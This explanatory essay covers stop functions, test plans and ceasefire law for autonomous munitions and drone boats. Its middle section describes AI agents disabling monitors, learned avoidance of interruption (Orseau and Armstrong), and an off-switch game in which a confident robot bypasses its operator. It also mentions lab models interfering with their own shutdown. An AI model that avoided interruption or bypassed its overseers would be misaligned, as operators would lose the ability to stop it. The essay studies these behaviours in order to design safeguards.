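Two accidents during US Navy tests in 2025 show that people can lose control of an uncrewed vessel even without jamming. On 23 June a support boat was towing a drone boat out of a California harbour when the drone's engine started. The drone accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers picked up the captain, who declined medical attention. The Navy blamed an "inadvertent command" but did not answer when asked whether it came from a person or a technical fault, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*.

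In July a drone boat stalled during another test off California. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, a second drone boat hit it, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. David Jeans of Reuters cites one anonymous source who attributed both accidents to human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Pentagon later paused a contract worth close to $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied software for some of the vessels.

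In June the towed boat started on a false command, and in July nothing stopped a moving boat before it hit a stationary one. Neither report mentions a stop order that failed to get through, but both incidents were failures of stop control in a broader sense. An interlock that someone had to remove by hand could have kept the towed boat's engine off, whatever command arrived. In July, a separate collision monitor might have stopped or turned the moving boat while the officials were still working on the software.

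The accidents also show why testers need to check a stop function on the complete system. If one company builds the vehicle and another writes the software that controls it, a stop order can work in each company's tests and still fail when the two systems are combined.

### When the controller is a learned system

Keeping the stop function separate matters more when a neural network finds and follows vehicles, because nobody can list everything the network might do. The Range Commanders Council prohibits hidden features in termination software and requires developers to document every feature. A large neural network could hardly meet those requirements. Designers can still use one to fly the munition, but they should keep it out of the monitor.

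An AI agent is software that plans and carries out many steps towards a goal. If it can change settings or write code, it could disable the monitor, perhaps by accident while fixing something else. Designers should give it no way to change the monitor's memory, set its clock or use its keys. Only a person should be able to renew permissions, so an agent that coordinates a swarm from the ground shouldn't hold the renewal keys either.

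Training can also teach a system to avoid interruption. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that earns 1 point for carrying a box in from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. On half its trips outside it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it in. Trips outside therefore earn 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner would rather have the boxes brought in. A munition trained in simulation could similarly learn to dive early, before the point when operators usually abort.

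They solve this by imposing the interruption on the robot's behavior without treating it as part of the task. They prove that Q-learning, a standard training method, still learns the best behavior for the original task, because it estimates each action's value as if the best available action will follow, even when an interruption forces a different one. A related method called Sarsa uses the action that actually follows, so it learns to avoid interruptions unless programmers modify it.

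The proof for these methods assumes a correct reward and a finite environment in which the robot can keep trying every action in every situation indefinitely. It also requires some interruptions to fail during learning, although the share that work must rise towards 100 percent. No one could accept those conditions in a live munition. However, Orseau and Armstrong point out that the problem is much simpler if designers add the interruption after learning has finished. This is a good reason to ban learning in flight.

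Enemy interference weakens the guarantee further. *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2018) points out that earlier work assumed the agent perceives its environment perfectly. It shows that when an adversary can create dangerous situations, designers have to trade the chance of learning the best behavior against the chance of escaping the danger.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) examines when a robot would have an incentive to leave its off switch working. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or let a human decide. Suppose an attack is worth 10 if the target is valid and −20 if it isn't, and the robot's software estimates a 70 percent chance that the target is valid. Acting at once is worth 1 on average (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20). Letting an operator decide is worth 7 if the operator is always right, and 5.7 if the operator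 is wrong 10 percent of the time.

If the software is 99 percent sure, acting at once has an expected value of 9.7. Waiting for an operator who is wrong 10 percent of the time has an expected value of about 8.9, so the robot does better by bypassing the operator.

The favourable result therefore needs a fairly rational human and a robot that is uncertain what the human wants. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) adds that a robot that is too uncertain defers so often that it is of little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human makes mistakes, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

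The game also assumes that the human's decision reaches the robot, which jamming can prevent. Targeting software can report 99 percent confidence and still be wrong, so a weapon's stop function shouldn't depend on whether the mission software calculates that it should defer to a human. An interlock avoids this dependence because it blocks the attack regardless of the software's confidence level.

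In laboratory tests, some AI models have at times avoided or interfered with their own shutdown. These results support designing the off switch so that the mission software can't interfere with it, though they don't show that any fielded weapon has resisted a stop order, or how often one would. A popular story from 2023, in which a simulated US Air Force drone attacked its operator for blocking its strikes, described a hypothetical scenario and isn't evidence. The Air Force ran no such simulation.

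### How many trials are enough?

If a stop function works with probability R, its chance of passing n independent trials without a failure is Rⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that R is at least some target, testers need enough trials that a system exactly at the target would have no more than a 5 percent chance of passing:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(R), rounded up

| Reliability to show | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
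|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | About 47,400 |

The Pentagon directive calls for "sufficient confidence" but gives no figure. Demonstrating the 99.99 percent claimed for the Gulf War mines this way would have taken almost 30,000 trials.

To have a good chance of passing, a manufacturer has to build a stop function that is more reliable than the test is meant to prove. A stop function that works 99.9 percent of the time has only a 5 percent chance of passing all 2,995 trials, while one that works 99.99 percent of the time has a 74 percent chance.

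The result applies only to the conditions of the test. A munition that turned away 299 times under a clear sky might never do so under jamming. If testers divide about 300 trials equally among ten kinds of fault, the 30 trials for each fault can show only about 90 percent reliability against it. Testers also have to report every series they run, because a stop function that works exactly 99 percent of the time has a 40 percent chance of passing at least one of ten 299-trial series.

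Few programs could carry out 2,995 test flights. A separate monitor is easier to test, because testers can connect it to a simulator on a bench and feed it artificial radio and navigation signals. At two minutes a trial, 2,995 trials would take about 100 hours. Testers should use many units, since thousands of trials on one monitor won't reveal a bad solder joint in another. They also need some flights to check that the simulator matches reality.

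### What test ranges require

The Range Commanders Council requires flight termination systems to be 99.9 percent reliable at 95 percent confidence, but it doesn't require the 2,995 flights without a failure that would be needed to demonstrate this by testing alone. It accepts that a system meets the figure if it follows the standard's design rules and passes its component tests and pre-flight checks. Designers must also submit a reliability analysis. The 99.9 percent is therefore mostly a prediction based on engineering rules rather than a measured success rate.

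Under the rules, no single failure may disable the system, and neither may the failure of another system on the vehicle. Its main power must also be independent. The radio signal must be at least 12 decibels (about 16 times) stronger than the receiver needs across 95 percent of the directions around the vehicle. The design of a typical single-flight electronic part must survive 24 temperature cycles spanning at least −34 to 71 degrees Celsius.

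The standard also covers lost links. With the fail-safe switched on, a timer starts when the expected signal disappears and ends the flight unless the signal returns in time. To reduce false stops, designers can connect two receivers so that the flight ends only when both detect a failure.

Meeting this standard wouldn't prove that a stop function works in combat. Range operators can plan for a vehicle to crash inside an evacuated area, and they choose transmitters strong enough to reach it throughout the flight. Operators of a munition over a town have neither advantage. The standard also makes termination irrevocable, whereas a wave-off has to leave the munition usable.

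At a missile range, the safety staff, rather than the program that owns the missile, operate the termination controls and approve changes to the system. This division of authority would carry over well to autonomous weapons, whose stop functions need testers who don't answer to the manager responsible for delivering the weapon on time.

### A test plan

The tests below cover the failures described so far and several software faults from the Range Commanders Council's list, such as clocks that speed up or slow down and inputs that stop refreshing.

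| Fault | What testers do | What the munition has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Lost order | Block the link in each phase of flight, including just before the last abort point | Follow the procedure for that phase, and stop attacking when the authority period ends |
| Delayed order | Hold up permissions and stop orders for seconds or minutes | Discard late permissions, but obey a late stop order unless a newer permission has arrived |
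| Repeated order | Replay recorded messages, and have the operator repeat a genuine stop order | Reject the recordings, and treat the operator's repeats as one order |
| False order | Send forged, damaged and random messages, including a flood of them | Reject them all, and still obey a genuine order during the flood |
| Clock fault | Make one clock run slow, run fast or stop | End the authority period on time, as measured by an outside clock |
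| Jammed navigation | Block satellite signals, then imitate them | Widen its safety margin, and stop when it can't confirm its position |
| Stale data | Feed the monitor the same sensor reading again and again | Detect that the data is old and stop relying on it |
| Software update | Install an approved update, then try an unapproved one | Pass all the other tests again, and reject the unapproved update |

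Testers also have to combine faults, because a jammer can block the link and satellite navigation together. The first seven faults make 21 pairs, so testing each pair 30 times would take 630 trials. Some trials should contain no fault, to measure how often the munition stops when it shouldn't.

Hobbs and colleagues say one advantage of run-time assurance is that engineers don't have to verify the monitor again when the main controller changes. The Range Commanders Council requires new validation after any change to termination software. Both positions make sense if the monitor is truly separate from the main controller. After an update to the mission software alone, testers could then run a shorter set of tests to confirm that the update hasn't created a new connection between the mission software and the monitor.

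### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer should be able to answer these questions from the evidence file, the collection of designs, analyses and test records that supports a weapon's approval:

- Which single failures would disable both the mission software and the stop function?
- What happens to the warhead if the monitor loses power or its clock stops?
- Can the mission software, or an AI agent on the ground, change the monitor or renew a permission?
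- Where does the monitor get its position, and what does it do when its sources disagree?
- At what distance from the target did the last successful abort begin, and how much operator and link delay did the test include?
- After testers cut the link, how long could the munition still attack, according to an outside clock?
- How many trials did each fault get, on how many different munitions, and how many failed before engineers made a fix?
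- How often did the munition stop without a reason?
- What has changed since the last full test, and who decided that a shorter one was enough?
- Did the people who ran the tests answer to the program that wanted the weapon approved?

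## When a ceasefire or stand-down order does not get through

A weapon whose stop function has passed every test on the range can still attack under an order that its commander has withdrawn. Suppose an army's drone crews launch three loitering munitions at 17:40 to search a stretch of road for military vehicles. Each has a 60-minute battery. At 17:52, enemy jamming that lasts all evening cuts the link to all three. At 17:55, the crews learn that negotiators have agreed on a ceasefire for 18:00. They repeatedly send stop orders, but none arrives.

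### Three designs after 18:00

The munition that can be aborted only by radio keeps searching until it attacks something or its battery dies at about 18:40. An order could still get through if the jamming ended at 18:15, but the enemy's jammer crew doesn't know it is blocking an order to stop.

The munition with a fixed 40-minute timeout stops attacking at 18:20. It has no crash point, so it circles until its battery runs out and comes down wherever it is.

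The munition with a 10-minute authority period last received a renewal at 17:52, so its permission to attack runs out at 18:02. It then flies to its preset crash point and crashes by 18:07. Even this munition could attack during the first two minutes of the ceasefire, because its crew had no reason to withhold the renewal at 17:52.

| Design | Latest possible attack | In the air until | Chance of an attack after 18:00 |
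|---|---|---|---|
| Radio abort only | 18:40 | 18:40 | 28% |
| Fixed timeout | 18:20 | 18:40 | 15% |
| Authority period and crash point | 18:02 | 18:07 | 2% |

The percentages are based on the assumption that each munition is still searching at 18:00 and finds targets at an average rate of 0.5 an hour. The true risk may be higher, because a ceasefire brings people into the open. Soldiers leave cover, ambulances collect the wounded, and families drive home on a road they had avoided.

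Command can't be sure that the munition with only a radio abort has stopped until its battery must be dead, which in good conditions might not be until 18:50. It can rely on the other two to stop on time, provided their timers work. If 200 munitions are in the air and each timer works 99.9 percent of the time, there is still about an 18 percent chance that at least one timer fails. At 18:02 command could therefore announce that the attacks should have ended, but it couldn't be nearly certain until the batteries had run out.

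### Why more messages don't help

Computer scientists know this difficulty as the two generals problem, or the coordinated attack problem, which Jim Gray described in 1978. Two divisions of an army camp on separate hills above an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture the messenger. One general proposes to attack at dawn but won't move without knowing that the message arrived. The other sends a confirmation but won't move without knowing that it arrived.

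No number of confirmations solves the problem. Suppose some exchange of messages did guarantee a joint attack. The enemy may capture the messenger carrying the last message. The general who sent it can't tell, so he attacks either way, and the other general must attack even if it never arrives. The last message is therefore unnecessary. The same reasoning applies to each earlier message, until the two generals are attacking without any communication, which neither was willing to do.

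In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) explain that the generals lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each message that arrives adds one more level of knowledge, but the generals need every level. Where delivery isn't guaranteed, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would also have been common knowledge without any messages. According to *Common knowledge revisited*, it follows that under any correct procedure, neither general ever attacks.

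The same reasoning applies to two enemy commanders who would each cease fire only if certain that the other would too. If they could communicate only over an unreliable link, neither could be certain, so neither would stop. Real ceasefires begin because commanders accept some risk that the other side will keep shooting.

A single munition has an easier task than the generals in the two generals problem, because it can break off its attack without knowing whether anyone else knows it received the order. One order and one reply are enough to stop it and confirm receipt, if both arrive. If each transmission of the order had an independent 50 percent chance of arriving, ten in a row would fail only about once in 1,000 times. But a steady jammer that blocks the first attempt will also block the tenth, so repeating the order gives no such assurance.

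A preset end time avoids the problem of a lost stand-down order because no message has to arrive. Halpern and Moses note that members of a system can hold the same information if it was "inserted into" them before they joined. If the crew loads an end time of 18:00 into every munition before launch, command and the munitions have the same end time from the start, and jamming can't remove it.

The drawback is that someone has to know the cutoff time before launch. In the example nobody did, so command could rely only on the limits it had already set. When talks are under way, a commander can load the same clock time into every munition, such as the earliest hour a ceasefire might begin, whereas timers that count from launch would end the attacks at different times.

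A ceasefire needs only a time by which every munition has stopped, so the munitions don't have to stop at exactly the same instant. Halpern and Moses show that practical systems can't achieve perfect simultaneity but can often achieve weaker goals, such as acting within a bounded time of one another.

### What silence reveals

A munition that has heard nothing for an hour might seem to have some evidence that its orders still stand. On a working link it does. Under complete jamming it has none, because it would hear nothing whether or not command had sent a stop order. The chance that its orders have changed is then the chance of a change since the last contact:

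chance of a change = 1 − (1 − daily rate)^days

With a 1 percent daily chance of a stop order, the probability that one has been issued is about 0.25 percent after six hours, 6.8 percent after a week and 26 percent after a month. If the link instead delivered 99 percent of stop orders, six hours of silence would reduce the first figure to about 0.0025 percent.

A constant rate is a poor assumption when negotiators are close to a deal. If there is an even chance of a ceasefire within 24 hours, and it is equally likely to come at any moment until it does, the chance that it comes within six hours is about 16 percent. The munition can't detect that a deal is close, so the commander has to shorten its limits before launch.

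A defender who fears stray munitions has good reason to keep jamming after the ceasefire begins at 18:00, so continued jamming is not a reliable sign that the war is still on.

### The submarines of May 1945

On the evening of 4 May 1945, Karl Dönitz, who had succeeded Hitler as Germany's head of state, ordered German ships and submarines to stop fighting from 08:00 the next day. At 17:40 on 5 May, the submarine U-853 torpedoed the American coal ship Black Point off Rhode Island, killing 12 men. US ships hunted down the submarine overnight, and everyone aboard died.

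Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Last Battle of the Atlantic* says U-853 more likely never received the order than that its captain ignored it. Mather's *The U-853 and Black Point* leaves both possibilities open. Another submarine, U-881, apparently never received the order. It was moving to attack an American aircraft carrier early on 6 May when a US escort ship sank it, killing all 54 of its crew, so failure to deliver a stop order can also lead to the deaths of the people it was meant for.

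On 7 May, three days after Dönitz's stand-down order, U-2336 sank two ships off Scotland, the Avondale Park and the Sneland I. Minnehallen's *DS Sneland I*, a Norwegian memorial page, lists seven dead from the Sneland I and describes it as uncertain whether the submarine's commander had received the order. The commander survived, and the submarine surrendered at Kiel a week later, according to PBS's *U-2336*.

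When Germany surrendered, the Allies ordered the 49 submarines still at sea to surface and fly a black flag. The flag let crews show they were complying without replying by radio. When U-234 surfaced on 10 May, its crew first heard of the surrender and suspected an Allied trick. The captain believed the message only after contacting another German submarine, whereas a munition usually has no second source for verifying an order.

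Some crews knew about the surrender and still refused to comply. U-530 attacked convoys both before and after the surrender announcement, then sailed to Argentina, arriving on 9 July. U-977 arrived there on 17 August. Until a missing submarine turned up, the Allies couldn't tell from its silence whether its crew had died, missed the order or decided to disobey.

### Drones and missiles after recent ceasefires

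The same uncertainty followed the two-week truce that the United States and Iran agreed on 7 April 2026. Iranian state television broadcast the supreme leader's order for all units to cease fire about two hours after President Trump announced the deal, according to Iran International's *Iran’s supreme leader orders all military units to cease fire* (2026). By the next day the United Arab Emirates had reported intercepting 17 ballistic missiles and 35 drones, and Kuwait 42 drones and four missiles, according to Fox News' *Trump’s Iran ceasefire rocked within hours amid reported missile, drone attacks* (2026).

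A strike hit a pumping station on Saudi Arabia's East-West oil pipeline at about 1 p.m. on 8 April, and one source blamed a drone, according to a Financial Times report cited in The War Zone's *Questions Loom Over Iran Ceasefire* (2026).

That was more than eight hours after the broadcast. A Shahed-type drone flies at roughly 180 kilometres an hour, so one launched before the order would probably have come down much earlier. Kuwait also said the drones it faced had been launched that morning. The attacks are therefore better evidence that launch crews did not receive or follow the order than that drones already in flight missed it.

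The Soufan Center's *An Already Tenuous Ceasefire in Iran Hovers on the Verge of Collapse* (2026) finds it unclear whether units of Iran's Revolutionary Guard did not receive the ceasefire order or disregarded it. The Guard has 31 separate commands, and early in the war Iran's foreign ministry described Guard units as isolated and acting on general instructions given in advance. Some units may also have opposed the truce.

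American attacks had made it harder for Iran to deliver the order. CNN's *Pentagon Gives Update on Iran War After Ceasefire Reached* (2026) reports that, at a Pentagon briefing on 8 April, General Dan Caine said more than 2,000 Iranian command-and-control sites had been destroyed, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the surviving forces "can't really talk and coordinate". Destroying an enemy's command network is a normal aim in war, but it also destroys the means of telling enemy units to stop, so an attacker who succeeds should expect a ceasefire to take effect late.

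Commanders seem to have successfully recalled at least one crewed aircraft. The War Zone reports that a B-52 bomber took off on 7 April, the day of the truce, and returned to its base in England the next morning with its weapons still under its wings. Observers inferred that commanders had called off its mission.

The closest case to the 18:00 example comes from March 2025, when President Putin agreed to pause attacks on Ukraine's energy facilities. Russia said seven of its drones were already on their way to such targets. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov told Reuters that Russia had shot them down, six with air defence systems and the seventh with a military aircraft. Russia did not say why it had not recalled them, but long-range drones of that period mostly flew preset routes, and many may have had no way to receive an order.

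Russia's claim that it shot down seven of its own drones to uphold an energy ceasefire may be untrue. Fornusek's *Russia claims it downed 7 own drones to uphold energy ceasefire* reports that Ukraine counted 145 drones and six missiles launched against it that night, and that the Kyiv Independent could not verify either side's account. If the claim is true, it shows another way to stop a weapon that no message can reach, though only while the weapon is within range of its owner's air defences.

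### Mines that outlast the truce

A mine without a timer stays armed after a ceasefire. In April 2026, US officials said Iran could not find all the mines it had laid in the Strait of Hormuz, according to Iran International's *US says Iran unable to locate naval mines in Strait of Hormuz* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Iran's deputy foreign minister denied the country was laying any. Experts told Toropin and McHugh (2026) that clearing the strait could take months.

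Just Security's *Mined and Blockaded* reports, citing US officials, that small boats laid the mines in the dark without mapping them, and that some then drifted. It estimates that Iran had 2,000 to 6,000 mines before the war. Caine said US forces had destroyed more than 95 percent of Iran's naval mines, but the remaining 5 percent could be 100 to 300 mines. Nobody has published a reliable count of how many were in the water.

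An article in Just Security argues that Iran's inability to find its mines does not excuse it, because Iran had a duty to make them harmless and is in breach for as long as they remain. The argument is stronger where it relies on customary law than where it relies on the 1907 Hague convention on sea mines, which applies only if every country in the war has joined it. No treaty imposes an equally specific duty on the owner of a jammed loitering munition.

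### The duty to cancel an attack

The general rule is in Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but the ICRC's study of customary law finds a similar duty that binds every state.

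A ceasefire doesn't trigger this duty by itself. A strike that destroys a tank after the ceasefire takes effect but harms no civilians may violate the ceasefire without violating Article 57. If the strike hits an ambulance, it may violate both. Destroying a truck arguably brings little military advantage once the fighting has ended, so even slight civilian harm would be excessive. The counterargument is that the truck may be back in use next week, since a ceasefire is only "a pause", as Caine put it.

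The duty also depends on what becomes apparent, and jamming can hide the facts because an operator without video can't see the ambulance. But the ceasefire itself is a warning, since anyone can foresee that civilians will start moving at 18:00.

The customary version of the rule requires the attacker to do everything "feasible" to cancel the attack. Amended Protocol II, the treaty on mines, defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. At 18:10, with the link jammed, cancelling the attack isn't possible. If feasibility were judged only at that moment, an army could escape the duty by buying weapons that nobody can recall.

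Another part of Article 57 closes most of that gap by requiring feasible precautions in the choice of weapons and methods. The assessment then depends on whether, at the 17:40 launch, the commander expected jamming, knew that a ceasefire was near, and could have used a shorter timeout or a weapon that a person could still stop. A commander with no alternative and no warning of the ceasefire has a good defence, but that defence is much weaker if the commander had been told at noon to expect a ceasefire that evening.

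### The comparison with shells and missiles

A gunner can't recall a shell, and most cruise missiles fly for many minutes or even hours with no way to abort them. Lawyers generally think the duty to cancel an attack lasts only while the attacker can still stop it. A law requiring every weapon to remain recallable would prohibit most of the world's artillery and missiles, and states have never agreed to such a ban.

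The comparison supports the legality of weapons without recall, but it is a weaker defence of long searches. A shell is in the air for about a minute, and a person chose where it would land. The number of weapons in the air when a ceasefire begins equals the launch rate multiplied by the flight time. At one launch a minute, an artillery battery has about one shell in the air, while a drone unit whose munitions each fly for an hour has about 60. To be sure of meeting an 18:00 deadline without recall, the gunners have to stop firing at 17:59 and the drone unit has to stop launching at 17:00.

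A cruise missile is the better comparison because it may also fly for an hour. But planners normally send it to a fixed place, so they know before launch what it will hit and can warn people away. The crew of a searching munition knows only the area and the type of target. It is fair to conclude that a weapon without recall can be lawful if its owner stops launching it early enough before a ceasefire, and that longer flights require stopping earlier.

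### Who answers for the strike

The state is the easiest party to hold responsible. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, it is responsible for all acts of its armed forces and may owe compensation for violations of the laws of war. This holds even if no individual intended the strike.

Individual guilt is harder to establish because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, though some courts have accepted recklessness. An operator who launched lawfully at 17:40 and spent the next hour sending stop orders has committed no crime. A commander who knew of the 18:00 deadline and launched a one-hour munition with no timeout at 17:55, under heavy jamming, has at least broken the ceasefire. If that commander also knew that civilians would be on the road, prosecutors might have a case. They might also have one against a superior who received the ceasefire order and didn't pass it on.

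An army attacked during a ceasefire has to decide how to respond long before any court rules on the attack. The 1907 Hague Regulations let a party renounce an armistice after a serious violation by the other side, and in urgent cases resume fighting at once. If private individuals broke the armistice on their own initiative, the injured party may only demand punishment or compensation. A munition that can't be recalled because its communications are jammed fits neither rule well, since the army launched it but no longer wanted the attack. The victims will probably think the violation was deliberate unless someone warned them.

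### What ceasefire terms can specify

Ceasefire terms can remove much of this ambiguity by setting separate deadlines for the last launch and the last impact. If the longest flight takes an hour, the terms could end launches at 17:00 and impacts at 18:00. Older armistices allowed time for word to spread. The 1918 armistice on the Western Front took effect about six hours after it was signed, and the 1953 Korean armistice 12 hours after. A longer delay leads to more deaths, because the fighting usually continues until the deadline.

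Each side could tell a mediator how many launched munitions it can't reach, roughly where they are and when the last must come down. In the example, the army would report three munitions and a latest time of 18:50, and the other side could keep people off the road until then. Commanders will dislike revealing this, but much of the information loses its value within the hour.

The parties could also agree to pause jamming for a few minutes at 18:00 on the frequencies that carry stop orders. This would be risky for the defender, because the pause might also help an attack. It would be safer to clear only a narrow band for short stop messages and keep jamming video and satellite navigation.

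Either side should be free to shoot down a stray munition without breaking the ceasefire. If a munition strikes before the declared latest time, the terms can require a joint investigation, with the launch records and order logs as evidence, before anyone retaliates. This protection should cover only the declared munitions, because otherwise a commander could attack deliberately and blame the jamming.

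The terms should name two independent channels for sending the order, so that a unit that doubts it, as U-234 did, can check it. A public broadcast is a good choice for one channel, because each unit that hears it knows that the others could have heard it too.

Mines and unexploded munitions need a longer schedule. The Korean armistice required each side to report the minefields it knew of in the demilitarized zone and set a deadline of several weeks for removing them, but many mines are still there. Such terms also depend on records made before the ceasefire, which a navy won't have if it laid its mines at night without mapping them.
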